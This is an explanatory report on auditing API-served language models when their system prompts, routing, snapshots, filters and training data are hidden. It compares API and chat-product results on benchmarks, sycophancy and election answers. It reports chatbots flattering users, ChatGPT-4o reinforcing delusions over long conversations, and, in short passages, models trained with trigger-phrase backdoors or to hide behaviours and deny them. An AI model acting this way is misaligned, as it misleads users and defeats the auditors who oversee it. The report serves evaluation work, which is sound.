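# Auditing AI models through an API when the system prompt and training data are hidden

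## What an outside evaluator of an API model can and cannot see

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their largest language models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the company's servers, which send text back. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay with the company. In an AI audit, university researchers, government institutes or specialised testing organisations run structured tests on these models to find out whether they give dangerous help, treat groups of people unequally or perform as well as their makers claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluators currently have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals.

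An external evaluator doesn't know several facts that can affect the result. The model may receive hidden instructions before the test question. The provider, the company that runs the model, usually keeps the training data private. The model name in the request does not prove which model answered. To judge how each gap affects an audit, one needs to know how a model produces text and what other software handles the request.

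### How a model produces text

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training runs very large amounts of text through the model and adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training adjusts the weights further using smaller, chosen material, such as example conversations and ratings of answers, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests.

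To write an answer, the serving software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature is a setting, *T*, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities first. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, but answers to the same prompt may still differ. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3 235B gave 80 distinct completions in 1,000 tries at temperature 0; the number of requests a server handles at once can change the arithmetic slightly.

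Some APIs return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For a one-token answer, a single reply with log-probabilities can replace hundreds of repeated queries. Asking the model to state its confidence is not an adequate substitute. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that nothing guarantees that the number a model writes matches the probability it computed.

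### One request, from message to answer

Suppose an evaluator with a paid account asks a model about handling a toxic chemical. The request contains the question, a model name, a few settings and perhaps some instructions. The evaluator controls and can log all of this. Everything after that happens on other people's machines, in an order that varies between providers.

A system prompt is a set of instructions from the provider or an application developer that software may place before the user's question. Users normally cannot see it. An evaluator who calls the API directly can write the developer's system prompt or leave it empty. In a finished product, such as an airline's chat assistant, the airline's developer has already written it. In both cases, the provider can add its own text. For example, Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* states that when a request includes tools, the API inserts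 a special system prompt, which is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 on the default setting.

Other additions can be detected only from the number of tokens billed. Parikh sent a range of models the question "What is today's date?" with no system prompt. GPT-4o billed 12 input tokens and Grok 4.7 billed 1,247. The number of extra tokens on Grok stayed the same whatever the message, and from the second call on, 1,152 of the tokens came from a cache of already processed text, so each call included the same prefix. Parikh could not see what the prefix contained. He also could not tell who had written it, because every call went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Billing sets only a lower bound on such additions, since five models stated the correct date without any visible charge for the information.

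The serving software then joins the instructions, the question and any earlier turns into one string, using a chat template that marks who wrote what. The evaluator supplies some of the parts but never sees the whole string. If the developer has published the template, a token count that doesn't match it can show that the software departed from it. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of check on 75 OpenRouter endpoints (named addresses that receive requests for a model) for open-weight models. According to Parikh, it found that 44% of them did not follow the official template.

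Routing determines which machine, and sometimes which model, handles a request. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems. Google offers "latest" model names that switch to new releases as they appear. OpenAI may downgrade a request from priority to standard service, and it reports the tier it used. Amazon Bedrock's prompt router picks a model by predicted quality and cost, then returns the model's name. As of 29 April 2026, none of the eight gave the caller a single portable record of the full route. Parts of that record have become easier to get. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) lists five routing products that return or record the chosen model in a named field, although an outside evaluator cannot verify that the field is accurate. The five include Microsoft Foundry, for which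 Schmalbach had found no documented record per answer.

An API request is answered by a snapshot, one fixed version of a model's weights. Where the provider offers dated names, such as Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", an evaluator can request a particular snapshot. But the evaluator cannot inspect the weights to confirm the match, and the date does not identify the numerical precision, hardware or serving software, which providers rarely disclose. Versions can differ sharply. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

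Decoding settings, such as temperature, were once the part of an API model that evaluators could count on controlling, but they now have less control. Anthropic's models no longer accept a temperature setting from Claude Opus 4.7 on, and OpenRouter states that it ignores the setting for that model. An evaluator who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter still gets an answer, but the setting is not applied, so a methods section that reports temperature 0 is wrong.

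Many models also produce reasoning text before they answer, and the caller may see none of it. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of Vietnamese administrative knowledge, set reasoning as low as each API allowed. The API's flags did not show whether a model had reasoned anyway, so the paper counted an answer as reasoned if the API returned reasoning text or if the reported output exceeded the visible answer's estimated length by more than 40 tokens. On one part of the test, 3,056 of 3,057 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 counted as reasoned. Whether a model reasons can also vary between endpoints that use the same model name. Of 15 endpoints that Parikh tested for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on at least 99% of calls, three never did, and one did on 38%.

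When a model calls a tool, how much the evaluator sees depends on where the tool runs. A client tool runs in the evaluator's own program, which can record every call and supply the result. A server tool, such as Anthropic's web search, runs on the provider's machines, and the evaluator sees only what the provider returns. Wang and colleagues also note that several serving systems discard the text a model writes alongside a tool call and return only the structured call.

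Filters may block a chemistry question before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. These filters are usually classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a text breaks a policy. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request to its current models returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", not an error. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason, but a category field identifies blocks by a classifier. Since June 2026, a caller can also have Anthropic retry a blocked Claude Fable 5 request on the older Opus 4.8, and the response notes the retry. Filters in closed systems generally go undocumented, so this is more information than many evaluators get elsewhere. An evaluator can use it to count the blocks,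 but cannot send test cases to the classifier alone.

The last step is post-processing, which is any further editing of the output, such as removing reasoning text. The evaluator receives the final text, a stop reason, token counts and any other fields the provider chooses to return, but no unedited version to compare with the final text.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts evaluators' access into four kinds. Black-box access lets them design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as sampling probabilities or some of the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a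 small change in an input or weight would change the output), and it lets evaluators train the model further. Outside-the-box access gives them information about the system's development and deployment, such as data, code, documentation and internal test results, and can accompany any of the other three.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views, illustrates how these levels of access differ. With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the same political question once as a self-described conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the replies. Log-probabilities could also reveal a lean towards the user's side that is too small to change the sampled answer. White-box access permits a test that Casper and colleagues describe, in which the evaluator trains a classifier on the model's activations to tell which side the user is on. If no classifier can, that is stronger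 evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of even-handed replies. With outside-the-box access, the evaluator could check the post-training data to see whether human raters had rewarded agreement.

Researchers do not all use "grey-box" in the same way. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, applies it to an evaluator who knows something about the audited application's users, rules and business setting, which would be outside-the-box information in Casper and colleagues' scheme. Researchers also disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, with advantages of its own, while Casper and colleagues consider it too little for a rigorous audit.

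### Three evaluators

An academic with a paid account has the same access as any other customer, to the released model with its filters on and its request rate limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such guardrails can obscure what a model is able to do, and that rate limits may leave too few answers for a statistically significant result. If the API returns log-probabilities, the academic also has limited grey-box access. Price need not be an obstacle, since Parikh's audit of 104 endpoints took 36,918 calls and cost 7.20 dollars.

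An organisation that tests under contract before release can reach a model that the public cannot yet use, and it may get extras such as a version without refusal training, access with filters switched off, or the model's reasoning text. But according to Charnock and colleagues, such evaluators still usually get black-box access, some information that they often cannot verify, and very little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The provider may also keep changing the model until release, in which case the contractor has tested a version that no customer will use.

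A regulator with legal powers can demand what the other two evaluators have to request. The statute determines what it can demand, and may grant a right to documents without a right to query or inspect the model. Casper and colleagues mention a 2023 US executive order, revoked by President Trump in January 2025, that required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government. Such an order provides outside-the-box access, but a regulator who has only the reports may know less about how the model behaves on a new question than the academic with the paid account.

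### The main hidden facts

The provider settles two hidden facts before the evaluator sends any request. One is the training data, which may include the test questions. The other is what post-training aimed at. The model's own account is poor evidence of that aim. In *AuditBench* (2026), models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them rarely admitted to them.

| Hidden fact | A wrong guess | A conclusion that then fails |
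|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing precedes the question | "The model lacks this dangerous knowledge", when an instruction told it not to answer |
| Snapshot | The name still refers to the weights tested in spring | "The spring score describes today's model" |
| Routing | One model gave all the answers | "This is the model's error rate", when a fallback model answered the hardest questions |
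| Decoding | Both models ran with reasoning off | "Model A is more capable than model B", when only A reasoned |
| Filters | The model itself refused | "The model will also refuse where this filter is absent" |
| Training data | The test questions were new to the model | "The model can solve unfamiliar problems of this kind" |
| Post-training aims | A model would report its own tendencies | "The model has no hidden behaviour, because it denied having one" |

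One observation can fit several rows. If the model refuses the chemistry question, the cause may be a line in the system prompt, a filter or post-training, and each has different consequences for someone using the same model in another product. A wrong guess in one row can also produce a false finding in another. When Wang and colleagues added extra system prompts to models that were what their providers claimed, two established tests that compare text outputs rejected the models' identity in most cases. An evaluator who assumed an empty system prompt would have wrongly accused those providers of swapping the model.

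## Model, endpoint or product: what an audit result is about

A name such as "Claude Sonnet 4.6" can refer to three things an evaluator might test. The first is the model, meaning the weights. The second is the API endpoint, which runs some version of the weights with the provider's templates, filters and default settings. The third is a product, such as the Claude website, where the provider adds its own system prompt, memory of earlier chats, web search and reply formatting. Most researchers test an endpoint, although most people only use a product.

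*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context validity" for whether a measurement made in one setting holds in another. The idea comes from the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, who distinguished between a test's content, the task it sets and the context in which it takes place. An audit of election answers could use voters' real questions and request the kind of answer voters need, but still mislead because voters don't ask their questions through an API.

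### The 2024 election dispute

Meta made roughly this objection to a study by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news organisation Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported the results. More than 40 experts, including state and local election officials, took part. According to *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024), the study used a custom software portal to query GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and the experts rated 130 responses. The portal sent its questions through APIs. In one example from *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a GPT-4 response stated that Texas voters could wear a MAGA hat to the polls, although Texas bans campaign clothing there. The experts rated 40% of the responses harmful, according to a later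 Proof News article, *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates*.

A Meta spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the findings were "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person would experience with a chatbot. Meta told CBS News that Llama 2 was a model for developers. When the company put the same prompts to Meta AI, its public assistant, most responses directed users to state election authorities. Meta repeated the argument after a later round of tests. The spokesman added, in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*, that Meta AI had referred Proof News to authoritative sources when Proof News tried it.

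Meta was right that testing Llama 2 through an API does not measure Meta AI, but "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies could build chatbots on Llama 2 that voters might use. Meta said such developers should read its guide to responsible use, but the spokesman was not sure whether the guide mentioned elections. The study gave evidence about the model those developers would build on, though it could not show how often a voter would meet a harmful answer, because that depends on which products voters use and what their makers have added.

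Companies don't always put stricter controls on the public product than on the API. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter who used the same portal describes how Claude refused to answer a question about climate change through the API, and how its answers varied with the route of access.

### The same questions through an API and a chat window

Wang and colleagues measured such differences across seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. They matched each option in a chat website's model menu to the provider's closest documented API name and sent the same prompts to both.

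They used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Because chat websites are slow to query, the team chose 858 informative questions from these six instead of using all 28,659. The other three benchmarks test social stereotypes (BBQ), expert factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience) and sycophancy (AITA, named after a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly).

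Much of the design is meant to rule out trivial explanations. A program waited until every session had selected its model, opened a new chat and prepared the prompt, then submitted the prompts within seconds of one another, so a model update would usually affect both sides. The team turned off memory and, for ChatGPT and Claude, all tools. They could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they began each Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. They converted the replies to plain text and graded both sets with the same software. One author checked 1,280 of the gradings by hand and agreed with 98.7% of them.

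They ran every question five times through the API and five times through the chat websites. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They also measured retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong. If a system answers a question correctly in four of five runs, its retest agreement on that question is 60%, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs agree. Retest agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the chat websites.

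| System | Average API lead in accuracy (points) | Largest API lead on one benchmark (points) | Retest agreement, API | Retest agreement, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 8.7 (TruthfulQA) | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 19.0 (WinoGrande) | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 28.4 (AITA) | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.8 (AITA) | 97.8% | 96.9% |
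| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 (AITA) | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 19.0 (AITA) | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 7.8 (AITA) | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The differences varied widely around this average. Of the 63 system-benchmark pairs, 42 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. A few differences favored the chat window. For example, GPT 5.3 Instant scored about 3 points higher there on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Across the eight benchmarks other than AITA, the API's average lead falls to about 2.3 points.

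The AITA result matters most for a safety audit. The test uses 100 pairs of posts. Each pair contains a real post in which the forum judged the poster to be in the right, and a rewritten version in which the poster is in the wrong. A model that sides with the poster both times counts as sycophantic on that pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on about 27% of pairs through the API and about 56% in the chat window, so an evaluator who tested only the API would have reported about half the product's rate.

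Rankings changed too. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by chat score, and compared the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation. When no systems tie, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of systems and *d*ᵢ is the number of places that system *i* moves between the lists. Identical lists give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The mean over the nine benchmarks was 0.52, which for seven systems corresponds to a typical move of about two places. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects where every system scored between 92% and 96%, it was 0.11. Some of that reshuffling is probably chance, since even two batches of API runs might not put such close scores in the same order. Still, buyers often use leaderboards to choose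 between systems with close scores, and there the API order said little about the chat order.

Wang and colleagues also compare the gap between API and chat with the gap between model versions. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored on average 5.0 points lower in chat than through the API. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points, regardless of which scored higher. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the loss in chat is like downgrading by a full version, because the newer Instant model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

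### Settings that did not close the gap

API tests would remain a good substitute for testing the chat product if an evaluator could reproduce the product by choosing the right API settings. Wang and colleagues tried three kinds of setting.

The team first took publicly circulated texts, said to be the hidden system prompts of the main chat products, and placed them before the API questions for five of the systems. Retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the chat windows' 94.8%, so the prompts may account for much of the chat windows' extra inconsistency. The prompts did not close the accuracy gap. The paper's text gives the average gap, ignoring direction, as 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them, but the 45 individual results in its table average about 3.8 and 4.2. By either calculation the prompts made little difference to the average,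 and 22 of the 45 comparisons still showed a significant gap.

In some cases, adding the circulated prompt moved the API score far past the chat score or away from it. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% on HellaSwag through the plain API and 91.3% in the chat window, but 63.0% through the API with the prompt. On AITA, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2% through the plain API, 68.1% in the chat window and 88.0% through the API with the prompt. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, or other parts of the product may counteract them. The experiment therefore cannot show what the real prompts do.

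The team then varied the sampling settings on four models and two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag, using three temperatures and two values of top-p, which restricts the choice of the next token to the most probable candidates. None of the eight model-and-benchmark combinations showed a significant change in accuracy. Reasoning settings made a significant difference in one combination, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

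These last two results are weaker than they look. Each setting had only three runs, and a 4.2-point difference between reasoning budgets for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HellaSwag was not statistically significant. The sweeps also left out AITA and WinoGrande, where the largest gaps appeared. So a difference in reasoning effort between the API and ChatGPT could still explain part of GPT 5.4 Thinking's 19-point loss on WinoGrande.

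Wang and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any one layer, because they could not observe several of them. The biggest unknown is the model snapshot, since no outsider can confirm that "GPT 5.3 Instant" in ChatGPT's menu and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" in the API run the same weights. Some of the gap may therefore be a difference between models. The provider may also use different hardware or numerical precision for its website, or assign accounts to experimental groups. The team checked whether accounts were treated differently. Three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% on BBQ, a spread that chance could plausibly produce, and the Claude and Gemini accounts differed by little more than a point. Large differences between those accounts are therefore unlikely, at least on that benchmark, but comparing accounts cannot reveal a difference that affects every chat user equally.

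The paper's main text says that every question was asked in a fresh chat, but an appendix says that the BBQ questions shared a session, so later questions were sent with earlier turns attached. A rerun with fresh chats gave almost the same scores for the two systems tested, 83.1% against 84.0% for Claude Haiku and 93.7% against 93.9% for ChatGPT Instant. Shared history therefore probably doesn't explain the BBQ gap.

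### Twenty turns with a trusting user

Benchmark questions usually take one turn, but some of the harms that worry the public develop over long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user with a taste for big ideas. Each conversation started from one of 14 opening messages, and Kimi K2 wrote the user's later messages. In one opening message, the user has slept two hours and thinks the lifts in the building are responding to him.

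The team ran each opening for 20 turns on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat website and an API, for a total of 56 conversations. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 then graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The figures below are the human graders' average totals per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

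| Setting | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours | Of the helpful: suggesting outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in its chat version. The difference in harmful behaviours was 5.3 points per turn, about 2.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 14 conversations per version. The difference was largest early in the conversations, and after about turn 15 the two versions behaved similarly. For ChatGPT-5, the difference in harmful behaviours was well within the margin of error. Its API version showed more helpful behaviour than its chat version, but the sample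 is too small to be confident about that.

The choice of API or chat also affects how much newer models appear to improve. Between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, harmful behaviour fell by a factor of about 6.5 in the API and about 3.3 on the website. Someone who tested only the API would have reported about twice the improvement that website users got.

The two human graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores for single behaviours on single turns was 0.41, and for harmful advice it was just 0.09. The correlation between their totals for harmful and helpful behaviour was higher, at 0.52. Each human agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other human. The main results held whichever grader the team used, so disagreement between graders is unlikely to have produced the large ChatGPT-4o gap, but it does make the figures for individual behaviours much less reliable.

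The API conversations also went through OpenRouter, the reseller described in the previous section. Kirgis and colleagues therefore compared OpenAI's website with OpenAI's endpoint as reached through another company, and they cannot rule out that the intermediary changed something. OpenAI had also announced that its website might send sensitive conversations to a different model, including one that reasons before answering. Kirgis and colleagues saw no indication that the API did the same. If the website was already switching models when a user seemed unwell, the study compared one model with a product that sometimes used another, which could help explain why ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as much on the website.

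Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run of the existing benchmark Spiral-Bench, which used the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. By October, helpful behaviour exceeded harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-5 was the only grader in this comparison, but inconsistent grading is unlikely to explain the change, because ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period.

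According to OpenAI's documentation, the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, much like Google's "latest" names, so a change of snapshot may explain the reversal. The comparison cannot show whether new weights, a new instruction or some other change caused it. An audit published in September based on the August run could have described behaviour that the endpoint no longer had. Auditors can detect this kind of drift if they keep repeating their queries.

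Evaluators can't use a fixed adjustment to convert an API score into a chat-window score, because the direction of the difference varied between this study and the benchmark study. On AITA, six of the seven systems were more sycophantic in the chat window, but in the long conversations, ChatGPT-4o was worse through the API. The studies don't contradict each other, since their models, dates and tasks all differ.

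### Moderation, and the layers between model and user

Filters may explain such differences, since a provider can apply them to one route and not another. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements on religion, politics, sexuality, hate speech and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, by API and by website, in one week of October 2025. They conclude that the websites consistently moderate more heavily than the APIs, but their data support a weaker claim.

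The result depends heavily on who judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an automated judge, rated the website's answer as more moderated on 78 of the ChatGPT statements and the API's on 5. The human annotators' counts were 3 for the website and 1 for the API with ChatGPT, and 6 and 4 with Gemini. A second automated judge, GPT-4o, had counts of 18 and 13 for ChatGPT and 18 and 9 for Gemini. If neither route were stricter, splits at least as uneven as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 47% of the time for ChatGPT and 12% for Gemini. A separate classifier reversed the pattern for Gemini, marking 89% of API answers as moderated and 78% of website answers.

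The study's design adds to the doubt. Lipphardt and colleagues collected only one answer per statement from each route, so they could not tell whether a difference came from the route or from ordinary variation between runs. They included no harmless statements for comparison. They also put their introductory instruction in the system prompt on the API but in the user's message on the website, and a model may treat the two differently.

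The difference in length was clearer. Gemini's API answers were 34% longer than its website answers, while ChatGPT's website answers were nearly twice as long as its API answers. The API and website did not produce the same text, but this is not evidence of stricter moderation, especially since the differences run in opposite directions for the two companies.

Neumann and Singh (2025) argue in *Caught in the Cascade* that auditors study either the underlying model or the finished application, and miss the "middle layers" between them: memory, system prompts, document search, tools and safety filters. Each layer works on the previous one's output. In their hypothetical example, a user tells a mental health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and the memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Following its therapeutic guidelines, the chatbot then treats the message as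 a workplace problem. The safety filter combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout.

Suppose the escalation was wrong. A test of the model would show that it can recognise distress, and a test of the application would show the escalation, but neither would show which step caused it. Testing each layer alone might not reveal the cause either, because each could be working as its owner intended. The model developer, the company that deploys the chatbot, the clinicians who write its guidelines and the user each control some of the layers and may see only their own. *Caught in the Cascade* is a position paper and measures none of these effects, but the experiment with circulated prompts supports its warning about studying layers one at a time, since changing a single layer sometimes made the API less like the product.

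### Which object to test

A regulator deciding what to audit should start from the duty the law imposes. If the law concerns what a model could help someone do, such as make a weapon, the audit should test the weights, because the same weights may serve many products with different filters, and a thief who copied them would get no filters. The evaluator then needs access with the filters off and without instructions to refuse. Even a direct test of the weights requires a prompt template and sampling settings, and the report has to state them because the score depends on them.

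If a law protects users from manipulation or unequal treatment, the regulator should test the product. Under a hypothetical rule that a chatbot may show sycophancy on no more than 40% of AITA pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pass when tested through the API (27%) but fail when tested in the chat window (56%). A regulator that can demand records can also ask which snapshot, system prompt and filters each route uses. That would answer the question Wang and colleagues had to leave open.

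A business that builds on an API should first test the endpoint exactly as it will use it, with the same reseller if there is one, a dated model name where the provider offers one, and its own system prompt, tools and reasoning settings. A published score obtained without a system prompt may be a poor guide. In the experiment with circulated prompts, adding a prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score by 25 points, more than the difference between any two of the seven systems on that benchmark. The business should then test its finished application, including the documents and filters it has added, because that is what its customers will use. Only the business can switch its own layers on and off one by one to see which of them change the answers.

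API scores can be a poor guide for a business that buys chat accounts for its staff. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API, but 0.7 points lower in the chat window. A business that chose its chat subscription from the API scores could pay more for a model that does no better at this task in the chat window.

A consumer group should test the product with the accounts and settings that ordinary people have. This is hard because the controls that make an experiment clean also make it less realistic. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and tools and used business accounts for ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which carry nothing over from earlier conversations. To learn what its members experience, the group should leave memory and search on, include free accounts, hold some long conversations as well as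 ask single questions, and repeat the tests on several dates.

Such tests cost more than calling the API. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the websites, failed, and entered their statements by hand. Wang and colleagues managed to automate them, but warn that terms of service may forbid it. A group with little money could use the API to look for likely problems and then check them in the product. But if it finds none through the API, it may stop there. With Claude Haiku's sycophancy, that would have meant missing half the problem. In the 2024 election case, a consumer group would have put the questions to Meta AI and to other companies' chatbots built on Llama 2, and published the number of harmful answers from each.

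## What outputs alone can and cannot establish

Suppose an evaluator sends an endpoint the same question 100 times and gets 30 refusals. The model may refuse this question 30% of the time, or the service may be running two versions, only one of which refuses. To cover both possibilities, call each combination of weights, system prompt, decoding settings and filters a configuration. The evaluator observes a mixture of configurations:

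$$P(y \mid x, u, t) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x, u, t)\, p_c(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *u* the user, *t* the time and *y* a possible answer. *p*_c(*y* | *x*) is the probability that configuration *c* gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*c* | *x*, *u*, *t*) is the probability that the service uses configuration *c* for that prompt, user and time. The evaluator can repeat queries to estimate the left side for the prompts, accounts and dates tested. Everything on the right side stays hidden, including the number of configurations.

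Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives figures for a real mixture of servers behind one model name. From 5 August 2025, a routing bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. The share grew after a load-balancing change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18%. Anthropic did not publish error rates, but if the right servers had failed 10% of coding tasks and the wrong ones 30%, an evaluator would have measured an error rate of about 10.2% in early August, 13.2% in the worst hour and 10.0% on Bedrock.

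The share also depended on the user. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Casper and colleagues call a system whose components keep changing a "black cloud" and consider it even harder to evaluate than a black box.

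### Different causes, same answers

The 30 refusals could come from a single model that refuses this question 30% of the time, or from a pair of models in which one always refuses, the other never does, and the first receives 30% of requests. If the service picks a model afresh for each request, both arrangements produce the same results, however often the evaluator repeats the question. If the service keeps each session on the same model, the evaluator can tell them apart by asking twice per session, since the single model would refuse both times in about 9% of sessions and the pair in about 30%. But even a clear result of 30% would not show whether the refusing configuration has different weights, a stricter filter or an extra line in its system prompt. This is an identification problem, meaning that several hidden arrangements predict the same observations.

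*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains a result that the mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956. For any experiment on a machine with a finite number of internal states, other machines exist that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart. Observations can therefore show some of what a system does, but never that it does nothing else. Fields also concludes that no finite record can prove that the same system produced every observation in it. A year of consistent answers from an API therefore does not prove that one model snapshot gave them all.

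Fields illustrates the problem with a Geiger counter that reads three counts per second. The source could be a piece of cobalt one metre away or a stronger piece of caesium two metres away. Someone who could also measure the distance might be able to tell which. Moore's theorem rules out treating an explanation as complete merely because it fits the data so far. Scientists can still form hypotheses and test them, as Fields stresses, and some explanations can still be more likely than others.

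A rival explanation for a language model's outputs is easy to construct. If someone adds a rule to any model so that its behaviour changes when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the two versions answer identically until somebody sends that phrase. Researchers have trained models to have hidden behaviours of this kind.

Claude Code users faced the identification problem in spring 2026, when they complained for six weeks about falling quality. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to the product caused the decline, and the API and the weights were unaffected. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April and removed four days later because it had hurt coding quality. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad,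 inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce it at first. Users correctly noticed a problem, but any who inferred from the bad answers that Anthropic had substituted weaker weights were wrong, if Anthropic's account is accurate. Outsiders cannot check that account.

A careful evaluator reports a finding without naming a cause. For example, *KBF* (2026) checks an endpoint against a trusted one by asking factual questions, and it reports a failed check only as an inconsistency between the two under the conditions tested.

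### Four kinds of claim

The easiest claim to establish is that a behaviour occurs. One answer is enough if the evaluator has read it correctly and logged the request, the account and the time. If a chatbot has once given working instructions for a nerve agent, later refusals do not change that finding. The log is important because others may be unable to reproduce the answer. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs depended on unrelated details, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

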